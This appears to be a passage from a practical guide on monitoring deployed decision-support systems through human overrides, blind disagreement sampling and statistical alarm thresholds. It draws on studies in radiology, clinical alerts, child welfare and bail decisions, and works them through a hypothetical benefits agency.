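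The X-ray study by Luis and colleagues shows why several assessors are needed. They tracked the software's outputs and asked four readers at each of two NHS trusts to accept or reject them in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the software stayed flat at one trust. At the other, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to their model. But only one of the four readers there showed a clear upward trend, another agreed less over time, and none crossed the control limits. The software did not change during the study, so the rise probably came from the readers. The researchers had no correct answers to compare the readers' decisions with, so they could not tell whether the rise reflected automation bias or justified trust.

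A single user can also distort a count. At the Mayo Clinic, radiologists can accept or reject the results of some AI tools or send them back for correction. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, report that the number of these responses to a body-composition tool jumped far above its control limit. One new user had caused the jump by mistakenly responding to that tool's results while looking at another tool's.

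The fourth condition helps the agency decide what to investigate. When referrals rise, the number of cases that only the system refers grows from 90 to 200. If most of the 110 extra cases involve self-employed applicants, the agency should check how the system treats irregular income. If they come from every group but score between 65 and 69, someone has probably lowered the cut-off. If they have no common feature, the assessors might have become stricter or more lenient.

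### What an override rate can show

Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 drug allergy alerts issued at an Alabama hospital in 2023 and found that prescribers had overridden 98.9% of them. The high override rate does not mean that the alert software had developed a fault. In 90% of cases, the doctor was prescribing a drug related to the one on the patient's allergy list, not that drug itself. In 70%, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert.

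Such a high rate is also useless as a warning, because it could rise by only 1.1 percentage points even if every alert became wrong overnight. The rate was 98.5% even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, which suggests that many doctors were responding out of habit. Doctors told the researchers that they often expect these alerts and select a meaningless reason to dismiss them.

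Doctors can also override an alert to postpone acting on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* looked at an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, and in 88% of those overrides they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

A change in the rate is more informative than its level, but the change may come from the users. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) covers 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital who received 2.7 million medication alerts over 18 months. The hospital made only minor revisions and routine database updates to the system, but the doctors' override rates were on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12. The rise was larger among doctors who received more alerts, which is consistent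 with fatigue. The benefits agency could see the same pattern among its busiest caseworkers.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes how the Mayo Clinic screened about 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert for faults. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. Graphs of the number of overridden alerts over time showed that eight of these were stable and three had risen sharply. The override rate did not distinguish the two groups, because staff overrode both about 95% of the time.

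One of the three alerts warned that a patient was not under the right infection precautions. Overrides of this alert rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one location. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to the software. The cause became clear only in interviews with clinical staff, who explained that the hospital had ended universal masking for COVID-19 at about that time and the alert no longer suited the new practice.

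### Finding faults in override comments

Wright and colleagues investigated four faulty alerts at Brigham and Women's. The hospital group it belongs to later found many more by reading the comments users typed when they overrode alerts. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) examined the 120 alert rules that had received at least ten comments in almost two years. One researcher read up to 50 comments on each rule and checked the complaints against patients' records and the rule's logic, and a second researcher then reviewed the findings.

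Of the 120 rules, 62 were broken and another 13 left out important information. Together they made up 27% of all the rules in use. The test for "broken" was strict, because one alert that contradicted the rule's own logic was enough. But the total is a minimum, since nobody investigated the rules with too few comments to study.

One broken rule warned about low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin. A user wrote "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3", meaning the patient's potassium was normal. The rule was misreading results that contained text instead of a number, such as a note that the blood sample had been damaged. After a repair, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. One doctor replied "you are stupid" to another rule, which recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one. The software had filed that drug under a different class.

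The researchers also looked for a quick way to identify the rules most worth investigating. They tried three rankings and counted how many of the top 20 rules really had a fault:

| Ranking | Faulty rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that received a comment | 8 | 0.49 |
| Share of comments with angry words or punctuation | 16 | 0.72 |
| Share of comments that a trained text classifier flagged | 17 | 0.74 |

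A random order would have put about 12 faulty rules in the top 20, so ranking the rules by comment frequency did not help. The list of angry words did nearly as well as the classifier and took much less work. The hospital group decided to have staff read every comment daily, with the angry ones highlighted.

Unlike a chart of the alert rate, this method can find a rule that has been wrong since launch, but it depends on people writing something useful. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that users in two Saudi hospitals typed a reason for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and that 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". The benefits agency has only 48 overrides a month, so it can ask caseworkers for one sentence each time, and the senior caseworker can read them all. These comments can reveal faulty referrals, but not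 missing ones.

### Comparing outputs with written reports

Radiologists write a report on every scan, including those that the AI did not flag, so software can compare their findings with the AI's output without requiring an extra assessment. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* did this for 332,809 head scans from 37 US radiology practices. An AI product had flagged 13,569 of them for bleeding in the skull, and a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, extracted the radiologists' findings from their reports. The reports agreed with the product's flags only 60% of the time, according to AuntMinnie's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*. Errors by the language model accounted for 0.5% of the disagreements.

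Such a comparison can also detect a small decline quickly. In the lung-clot study that Aidoc summarised, a 2–3% fall in the software's specificity doubled or tripled the number of discrepancies, and the monitoring could detect this within about three weeks. Most scans show no clot, so even a slightly higher false positive rate produces many extra flags.

However, radiologists who see the AI's output before writing these reports may adjust them to match it, as Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI monitoring, warn in *New Epochs in AI Supervision* (2023). They write that a parallel blind reading would be ideal. A hospital could use the automated comparison for every scan and have radiologists read a small random sample blind to find out how much the AI influences the reports.

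The language model that reads the reports needs checking too. *RADAR Real time AI Data Assessment and Reporting* (Flanders, 2025) used several language models to extract findings from the same kind of report, and kappa ranged from 0.14 to 0.78. The project dropped the weakest models, used the consensus of the rest and compared it with experts' readings of some of the reports.

If caseworkers write a note on each application, the benefits agency could have a language model read the notes in the same way. If the model misread 2% of 2,000 notes, it would create about 36 false disagreements a month and hide about four of the 180 real ones. Measured disagreement would rise from 9% to 10.6%, and a new version of the language model could change that figure again even if the system and the caseworkers stayed the same.

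## Deciding what disagreement means

In the month when the benefits agency's system refers more people, blind disagreement rises from 9% to 14%. The caseworkers would still refer 240 applications, while the system refers 360, so it is the system's outputs that have changed. The system may be right to refer more people if the confusing new form has introduced a kind of error that caseworkers overlook. Lasting disagreement has four main explanations, and more than one can apply.

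| Explanation | Example at the benefits agency | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The system has worsened | The income field arrives empty | Full checks, or a panel that sees neither answer, mostly support the caseworkers |
| The assessors are wrong or have changed | Caseworkers overlook a new kind of error, or a new team is more lenient | Checks or the panel mostly support the system, a few caseworkers account for most disagreements, or caseworkers now judge old applications differently |
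| The two answer different questions | The system looks for conflicting entries, while caseworkers ask whether a check is worth the time | Written reasons accept the system's finding but reject the check |
| The assessor knows something the system does not | An employer has confirmed the applicant's wages by phone | Written reasons cite facts that the system never received |

### Telling the explanations apart

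The best evidence is what later turns out to be true. The agency could fully check a random 50 of the 200 applications that only the system would refer. If the checks find errors in five of the 50, the system is mostly wrong about these cases, and if they find errors in 35, the caseworkers are mostly wrong.

Many operators cannot get such outcomes, or get them only for cases where someone acted. They can use an expert panel instead. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) used a panel to judge both radiologists and software on chest X-rays, where definitive tests often do not exist. Five experienced chest specialists assessed each of 324 patients from the X-ray and clinical history, without the software's predictions. The researchers counted a condition as present if the average of the five probability estimates was above 50%.

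A reviewer's judgment is weaker evidence when the reviewer knows who gave each answer. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a senior radiologist reviewed the 546 scans on which the software and the original report differed, and sided with the report on all but two. The software may have been that poor, but the reviewer could see both answers and may have given a colleague the benefit of the doubt.

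The panel also needs some cases where the system and the assessor agreed. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, pathologists in Wales finished their reports before anyone ran the AI, so its output could not influence them. At least two experts then settled each discrepancy. But the researchers accepted the diagnosis without review when the AI and the report agreed, so an abnormality that both missed would count as a correct result.

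Outcomes and panels show whether the system or the caseworkers are right, but not which has changed. To find that out, the agency can test both on old cases. It already reruns a reference set through the system, and it can give the same applications to caseworkers without showing them the earlier answers. If caseworkers referred 60 of 500 stored applications at launch and now refer only 40, their standards have changed. If both the system and the caseworkers treat the old applications as they did before, the cause of the disagreement is probably in the new ones.

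Comparing assessors helps only if they get similar cases, so the agency should assign the sampled applications at random. It also needs enough applications per assessor. An assessor who judges 30 applications a month and has a true disagreement rate of 14% could easily record a monthly rate anywhere from 2% to 26%. Over a year, the range narrows to about 10% to 18%.

Written reasons are the cheapest evidence, and often the quickest way to separate the last two explanations from the others:

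| Caseworker's reason for rejecting a referral | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "The payslip is in the file" | The system is wrong |
| "Payslip missing, but it could only change the payment by £3" | The system and the caseworker are answering different questions |
| "Employer confirmed her wages by phone" | The caseworker knows more |
| "Looks fine to me" | Nothing yet, so a second caseworker should judge the application |

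People can also invent a reason for a disagreement afterwards, so the agency should test the explanation. If it suspects that caseworkers and the system are answering different questions, it can ask caseworkers both whether they could work out the right payment from the application and whether they would send it for checks. If they agree with the system on the first question and differ only on the second, the system is doing what its documentation describes.

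If the agency suspects that caseworkers disagree with the system because they know something it doesn't, it can give one panel only the data the system received and another panel the full file. If only the second panel sides with the caseworkers, the missing information explains the disagreement. Agarwal and colleagues did something similar by varying whether radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the software never received. The radiologists' estimates were on average 4% closer to the specialists' standard when they saw the history.

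### When people corrected the system

Staff on the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them. For a time, a fault made some database queries return zeros, so staff saw the wrong score for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen.

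Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families in the first group later received services, compared with 15% in the second.

Staff also resisted some scores that were too high. They had to investigate calls with the highest scores unless a supervisor approved an exception. They investigated 66% of these calls overall, but only 57% of those that the fault had wrongly placed in this group. At lower scores, they showed little sign of correcting overestimates.

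Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated 58% of the calls that deserved one of the highest scores. Afterwards they investigated 71%, so they had not simply ignored the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still look up the correct records and had learned the job without a score. It is not known whether people hired later would do as well.

The staff apparently corrected individual cases without recognising the fault behind them. They investigated around 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of the calls whose correct scores were that low. An operator who compared the investigation rate at each score with the expected rate could have noticed the fault.

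Staff can also be right to depart from a correct score. In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, child protection teams in another US county could consult a risk score for some families but not for others. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that hospital admissions for child injuries were 21% lower in the group with the score, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores.

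The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, but the teams had to decide whether an investigation would help. Their discussion notes suggest the score led them to think more about things it did not cover, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. If the county had counted every departure from the score as a mistake, it would have misjudged a process that was protecting children better.

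### When the system was the better judge

The software that Agarwal and colleagues tested was more accurate than 78% of their 227 radiologists, but showing the radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions helped when the software was confident that a condition was absent and reduced accuracy when it was uncertain.

To find out why, the researchers modelled how radiologists combined the two sources of evidence:

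log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

If the two sources were independent, someone who combined them correctly would have b = d = 1. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.87. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having a condition (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's prediction is six times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. The odds should rise to 6 to 4, or a 60% chance. With the estimated weights, and leaving out the model's constant term, the radiologist would end up at only 32%.

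Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. They therefore counted some evidence twice, which helps explain how an uncertain prediction could make them less accurate.

People outside radiology also underweight good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

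Overrides can also be wrong in real decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large US city, where an algorithm recommends whether to release each defendant before trial. For each judge, it compared the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again with the estimated share if the algorithm had released the same proportion of defendants. The release rates need to match because a stricter judge will see less misconduct without being any better at predicting it.

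Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so these results depend on estimates from differences between judges who received cases more or less at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so a judge's override rate does not show whether the overrides are good. The two groups based their overrides on different information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, which the algorithm did not use. The others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about an unrelated defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime.

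In medical studies that check disagreements against an independently established answer, sometimes the clinicians are right and sometimes the software is. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five of seven radiologists contradicted the software 86 times and were right 76 times. But five radiologists who agree are a much stronger check than the single caseworker who usually handles an application.

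*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) used biopsies and two years of follow-up to establish which of 500 women had cancer. The software's AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.90 for consultants and about 0.85 for trainees. Its advantage over the trainees was probably not due to chance, though its advantage over the consultants could be. An override by a consultant should therefore count more heavily against a system than an override by a trainee.

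### Radiologists and lung clots

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at eight US hospital sites. Radiologists accepted 84% of its positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. Some radiologists rejected about half of the positive findings, and others rejected almost none.

If the scans were assigned roughly at random, a spread like this suggests differences among the radiologists, since they all used the same software. But some of the spread must be chance, because the typical radiologist in the quarter with the fewest scans read only seven, and the software flags about one scan in ten.

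The researchers looked at second scans within 30 days to see how disagreements turned out. Only 3.8% of patients had one. The published percentages imply that in 26 of these patients, the software had flagged a clot on the first scan and the radiologist had rejected the finding. On the second scan, the software and the radiologist both found no clot in 17 of the 26, and both found a clot in 8. In another 48 patients, only the radiologist had reported a clot on the first scan. On the second scan, both found no clot in 26 of the 48.

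These figures don't show who was right. A patient diagnosed with a clot normally gets blood thinners, so the clot may have gone by the second scan. A patient whose first scan was clear may have developed a clot since. Doctors also choose whom to scan again, and they probably choose patients who are still unwell. An operator would do better to have a panel reread the original scans than to use follow-up as evidence.

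### When disagreement falls

The radiologists rejected 30% of flagged scans in the first year and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or may have stopped questioning it.

The second explanation is automation bias, which causes two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, such as when a caseworker sends a sound application for checks because the system referred it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

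If the radiologists had merely started to accept flags they would once have rejected, they would have diagnosed clots in about an additional 2% of all scans. The researchers saw no discernible change in the diagnosis rate, but the monthly rate ranged from 7% to 14%, so an increase of that size would be easy to miss.

To measure automation bias directly, researchers need to know what people would have decided alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice made them more accurate overall, but about 7% of the time, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

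The effect can be much stronger. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers first built trust with ten correct suggestions and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so these results do not indicate how often such errors occur in practice.

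Training people about AI may not be enough to prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult the chatbot GPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, doctors who received advice with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct advice.

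The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If the benefits agency's caseworkers can accept a referral with one click but must fill in a form to override it, they may accept some referrals just to avoid the form.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not report it tested experts on tasks that resembled their normal work. Among the nine that did, the evidence was much weaker in studies that also tested experts on such tasks. Many of the others used paid online participants who had little reason to check the advice.

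Blind assessment lets an operator check its staff for automation bias. Suppose overrides at the benefits agency fall from 48 to 27 a month, while the system still makes 240 referrals and every override is still correct. The table compares two possible causes.

| In one month | At the start | The system has improved | Caseworkers question it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals overridden | 48 | 27 | 27 |
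| Agreement in ordinary work | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| Referrals that blind assessors would reject | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Blind agreement on referrals | 62.5% | 79% | 62.5% |
| Checks that find no error | 42 of 192 (22%) | 23 of 213 (11%) | 63 of 213 (30%) |

The override rate is the same in the last two columns. In the last column, agreement in ordinary work has risen while blind agreement has stayed flat, so seeing the output must be changing more decisions than before. Applicants are worse off, because 21 more of them a month go through a check that finds nothing.

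Flat agreement in the blind sample does not prove automation bias, however. Caseworkers may have learned that the system detects errors they miss, and may sensibly defer to it. In that case, the extra checks would find errors, so the agency needs their results as well as the blind sample.

### Human decisions that the system has influenced

Automation bias also distorts the data operators use to judge a system. Suppose the agency measures accuracy by how often caseworkers accept a referral. Measured accuracy rises from 80% to 89% as caseworkers question the system less, although its outputs have not changed and only 62.5% of its referrals are correct.

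The 50 errors a month that the system misses may never enter these records, in which case it appears to catch every known error.

Retraining on these records would make matters worse. If the provider treated "sent for checks" as the correct answer, the new version would learn to refer applications like the 63 sound ones that caseworkers wrongly sent for checks, and to leave alone applications like the 50 whose errors they missed. It would also do well on a test set from the same months, because the test answers contain the same mistakes.

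A recommendation can influence decisions even when it gives people no new information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Testing the algorithm against those decisions would therefore partly compare it with its own recommendations.

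A system's output can also affect how much people agree with each other. In the fracture study, agreement among the radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used the software, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The software may have helped them all find the right answer, but their judgments were no longer independent. If all the members of a panel have seen the system's output, they can all agree on a wrong answer.

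The agency can avoid most of this by evaluating the system only on blind judgments and the results of random checks. If the provider needs more training data than these supply, it can also train on ordinary decisions, but should keep them out of the final test. The agency's own test may still show that the new version has learned to repeat old mistakes.

### How far to trust either side

The case for letting caseworkers overrule the system is strongest when they can see information it lacks or can check its inputs. The hotline staff in Allegheny County could do both. Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had used the score alone to choose whom to investigate, and found that teams with the score probably did better. Their trial had no score-only group, so this comparison depends on modelling.

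One reason to use the system to question caseworkers is that people are inconsistent. Two of the agency's caseworkers give different answers on 7% of applications, so the treatment of those applicants depends on who opens the file. The same version of a rule-based or statistical system normally treats identical applications identically. But its mistakes affect everyone in the same position, while a caseworker's mistake affects only that caseworker's applicants.

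Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most of their X-ray cases should go either to a radiologist or to the software, and rarely to a radiologist who has seen the software's prediction. This would preserve two independent opinions, but it would not work well for a benefits agency if the law or the system's documentation requires a person to decide every case. Angelova and colleagues argue that no single rule for human oversight suits everyone, because a rule that restrains poor judges also restrains the few who improve on the algorithm.

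It makes sense for the benefits agency not to assume that either the system or the caseworkers are right when they disagree. Each month, it could send a random sample of overridden referrals and a random sample of accepted ones to a second caseworker, who sees neither the system's output nor the first decision. The agency could use the overridden cases to test the caseworkers' judgment, and the accepted ones to test whether caseworkers still exercise judgment or simply accept the system's output. After a year, it could see which kinds of override the second caseworker usually agrees with. If caseworkers are nearly always right to override the system about self-employed applicants but no better than chance about missing payslips, the agency should treat a rise in overrides about self-employed applicants as a warning about the system, and a rise in those about missing payslips as a reason to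 look at the caseworkers.

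## Setting thresholds that people will act on

Before the benefits agency can treat a rise in overrides or referrals as a warning, it needs a threshold. To set one, it must decide how large a change matters and how sure it must be that the change is not due to chance. Dolin and colleagues treat these as separate decisions. The operator chooses how large a drop in performance to tolerate based on practical concerns, such as harm to patients, and also chooses the error rates of the statistical test.

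Suppose the agency's caseworkers can handle 20 extra referrals a month, which would raise the referral rate by 1 percentage point. The table compares the usual limit, three standard errors above the 12% baseline, with a limit three standard errors above 13%, the highest rate the caseworkers can handle.

| Applications a month | Limit above 12% | Extra referrals at that limit | Limit above 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
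| 50 | 25.8% | 7 | 27.3% |
| 2,000 | 14.2% | 44 | 15.3% |
| 200,000 | 12.2% | 436 | 13.2% |

With 200,000 applications, a significance test alone gives an alarm when referrals rise by less than 2%, which would mean about four extra referrals a month at the agency. HQIP's *NCAPOP Outlier Guidance* (2025), which covers national clinical audits in England and Wales, similarly cautions that a statistically significant difference may not be clinically significant in a hospital with many patients. With 50 applications, a rule based on the size of the change alone gives frequent false alarms. If the small office raised an alarm whenever its rate exceeded 13%, chance would trigger an alarm in 39% of months.

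### Groups with few cases

The power of a threshold is the chance that a real change of a given size triggers the alarm. Like the small office, a group with 50 cases a month needs 13 referrals instead of six to cross three standard errors. Even if the system started referring the group twice as often, most months would stay below the limit. Pooling six months of cases helps:

| | One month (50 cases) | Six months (300 cases) |
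|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 25.8% | 17.6% |
| Referrals needed for an alarm | 13 | 53 |
| Power if the rate rises to 18% | 10% | 59% |
| Power if the rate doubles to 24% | 42% | Over 99% |
| Chance of a false alarm | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Six separate monthly checks would have a 48% chance of detecting the rise to 18% at least once, and a 3% chance of at least one false alarm. Pooling the six months of data makes detection more likely and false alarms less likely, but the agency has to wait six months for the result. Monthly checks would detect a doubling after 2.4 months on average. A rolling six-month total is a reasonable compromise that would probably detect a doubling by the third or fourth month. However, because successive totals share most of their data, one false alarm can last for several months.

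The agency can also work out in advance how many cases it needs. For a limit of three standard errors, the number is roughly

n = [(3 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + z × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₁ is the rate it wants to detect and z is 0.84 for a power of 80%. To detect a rise from 12% to 16%, it needs about 1,030 cases. The whole agency handles that many in about two weeks, but the group would take 21 months. If the agency cannot wait that long, it should have people review the group's cases directly.

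### Watching many figures at once

Statisticians describe how often alarms occur by the average run length, the average number of checks before one goes off. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, part of an online textbook on control charts, gives the formulas:

average run length if nothing has changed = 1 / α

average run length after a change = 1 / power

where α is the chance of a false alarm at each check. With limits of three standard errors, α is 0.27%, which gives the figure of one false alarm in about 370 checks.

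The agency's specification has nine measures, and splitting them by group could easily produce 40 monthly series. With a threshold of three standard errors, 40 independent series give a false alarm about once every nine months, compared with nearly two a month at two standard errors.

Staff will judge alarms by how often they turn out to be real. Suppose one monthly figure in 100 reflects a real shift as large as a rise in referrals from 12% to 14%, and each figure is based on 2,000 cases. With the alarm threshold set at two standard errors, about one alarm in seven would be real. Raising the threshold to three standard errors would increase that to about six in ten. However, the agency would then catch only 41% of the shifted figures, compared with 76% at the lower threshold.

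The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for many comparisons, divides the permitted false-alarm rate equally among the series. To get only one false alarm in 370 months across all 40 series, the agency would need limits of about four standard errors. The power to detect a rise to 14% would then fall from 41% to 12%, which seems too large a loss.

A less severe approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Each month, the agency would calculate a p-value for each series, which is the chance of a result at least that extreme if nothing had changed. It would sort the 40 p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest k for which

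kth smallest p-value ≤ (k / 40) × 10%

The agency would then investigate the first k series. If the smallest p-values were 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006, 0.02 and 0.04, the cut-offs would be 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so it would investigate three series. The Bonferroni correction at 10% would flag only the first. This version treats each month as a separate batch. Dolin and colleagues recommend related methods that control the false discovery rate as new results arrive.

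The agency could also set alarms on fewer series. With alarms on five main series at three standard errors, it would get a false alarm about once every six years, and it could use the other 35 series to look for the cause when an alarm goes off. If a group is at particular risk, its series should be among the five, or nobody will look at it until another series sets off an alarm.

### What a missed month costs

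Walter Shewhart, who introduced the control chart in 1924, settled on three standard deviations partly by weighing the cost of needless searches for a cause. A 2008 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare on manufacturing points out that "there's nothing magic" about that number, and that a factory should move its limits if false alarms or bad parts become more expensive. The agency can do the same with a rough formula:

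cost per month = α × C + s × (W − 1) × H

Here C is the cost of an investigation, s is the chance that a fault starts in a given month, W is the average number of months until the alarm, and H is the harm from each month a fault goes undetected.

Suppose an investigation costs £2,000 in staff time, and a fault that raises referrals to 14% starts once every 50 months. The fault causes 40 needless checks a month at £100 each, so each month it goes undetected costs £4,000.

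| Limit | Months between false alarms | Months missed per fault | Cost per month | Cost if a missed month is ten times as harmful | Cost if an investigation is ten times as expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 22 | 0.3 | £116 | £344 | £935 |
| 2.5 standard errors | 81 | 0.7 | £80 | £573 | £303 |
| 3 standard errors | 370 | 1.4 | £121 | £1,165 | £170 |

With the original figures, the cheapest of these limits is 2.5 standard errors. It falls to 2 if missed months do more harm and rises to 3 if investigations are expensive. The conventional limit therefore makes sense mainly for an operator whose investigations cost a lot compared with the harm of waiting.

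H is the hardest number to estimate. The £100 might cover a caseworker's time but not the hardship of a late payment. Rises and falls in referrals can also have different costs, because a fall means that errors go through to payment. The upper and lower limits therefore need not be equally far from the baseline. Even a rough estimate is useful, because managers can argue about the £100 more easily than about the number of standard errors.

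### Thresholds that others have published

Banks have one of the most fully specified sets of thresholds. They use models to estimate how much they could lose on their trades in a day, and a model set at 99% confidence should underestimate the loss on only 1% of days. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, an international banking standard in force since 2023, counts these underestimates over 250 trading days. Up to four put the model in a green zone, five to nine in an amber zone and ten or more in a red zone. In the amber zone, the bank must hold more capital. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the requirement further or can forbid the bank to use the model to calculate its capital requirement.

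The error rates of these zones are easy to calculate, assuming that exceptions occur independently:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Accurate model (1% of days) | Model with three times too many exceptions (3% of days) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more (amber or red) | 11% | 87% |
| 10 or more (red) | 0.03% | 22% |

No single limit reliably catches faulty models while rarely flagging good ones. With a limit of seven, a supervisor would wrongly accept the faulty model 37.5% of the time, according to *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, from Saudi Arabia's central bank (SAMA). With two limits, a supervisor can respond mildly to weak evidence and severely to strong evidence. The Basel Committee's *Application guidance* acknowledges that such tests cannot catch every bad model without also flagging many good ones, but prefers a clear, imperfect framework to pure judgement.

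Hospital audits in England and Wales also use two limits. HQIP normally defines an alert as a result more than two standard deviations from the expected one, and an alarm as more than three. For alarms, it sets deadlines and names who must act. The audit team has ten working days to check its data and another five to inform the hospital's lead clinician, who has 25 to reply. The team then has 20 to review the reply and five to notify the chief executive. These steps can take 65 working days, or about three months. That may suit a periodic audit, but the benefits agency would process some 6,000 applications in that time.

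A separate English system, run from Imperial College London, warns hospitals when deaths for a diagnosis or procedure stay higher than expected. Its threshold allows a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in 12 months. Aylin (2018) evaluated the system and found that the alerts reflected aspects of the quality of care and that hospitals valued them. This evidence comes from real use, but it concerns deaths rather than AI outputs.

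Published limits for AI systems have had less testing. In the *KAISEN* simulations of CUSUM limits, the average time between false alarms was 10 monitoring periods with a limit of four standard deviations, 21 with six and 52 with eight. On an ordinary control chart, a limit of four standard deviations would almost never give a false alarm. An operator who copies a limit therefore has to copy the method too, and should simulate the false-alarm rate on local data.

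Other limits are only illustrations. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* suggests an alert if the PSI exceeds the customary 0.25 or if accuracy differs by more than 10% between subgroups. If the system is right on 93% of applications, a group with 20 assessed cases would fall more than 10 percentage points below that figure by chance about one time in 20.

Several official documents leave operators to set their own thresholds. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US bank regulators, refers to each bank's own performance thresholds and excludes generative and agentic AI. The Norwegian Directorate of Health lists what hospitals may monitor, such as input data and discrepancies between predictions and clinical outcomes, but sets no limits for them. *Large language models require a new form of oversight*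 (2026) acknowledges that researchers still have to define thresholds for detecting errors in language models used in health care.

### Watch, investigate, suspend

The agency can combine the banks' graded consequences with HQIP's named owners and deadlines. It can also require some changes to persist before they trigger a response. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) suggests that waiting for the next sample after a small shift may reduce false alarms while missing only slightly more real changes.

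At the agency, a single month falls more than two standard errors from the baseline by chance about once in 22 months. Two in a row on the same side occur by chance about once in 990 months. If the true rate rose to 14%, this two-month rule would take about three months to raise an alarm, compared with 2.4 months for a single-month limit of three standard errors. But for a very large jump, waiting a second month would only add harm.

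| Level | Referral rate | Overrides, out of 240 referrals | Duration | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Above 13.5% or below 10.5% | 61 or more, or 35 or fewer | One month | Data analyst | Check the data within five working days |
| Investigate | Above 14.2% or below 9.8% | 67 or more, or 29 or fewer | One month, or two months in a row at watch level in the same direction | Senior caseworker | Report the likely cause within ten working days |
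| Suspend | 18% or more, or 6% or less | Half of referrals or more | One week, unless the agency has already confirmed a harmless cause | Head of operations | Decide within one working day |

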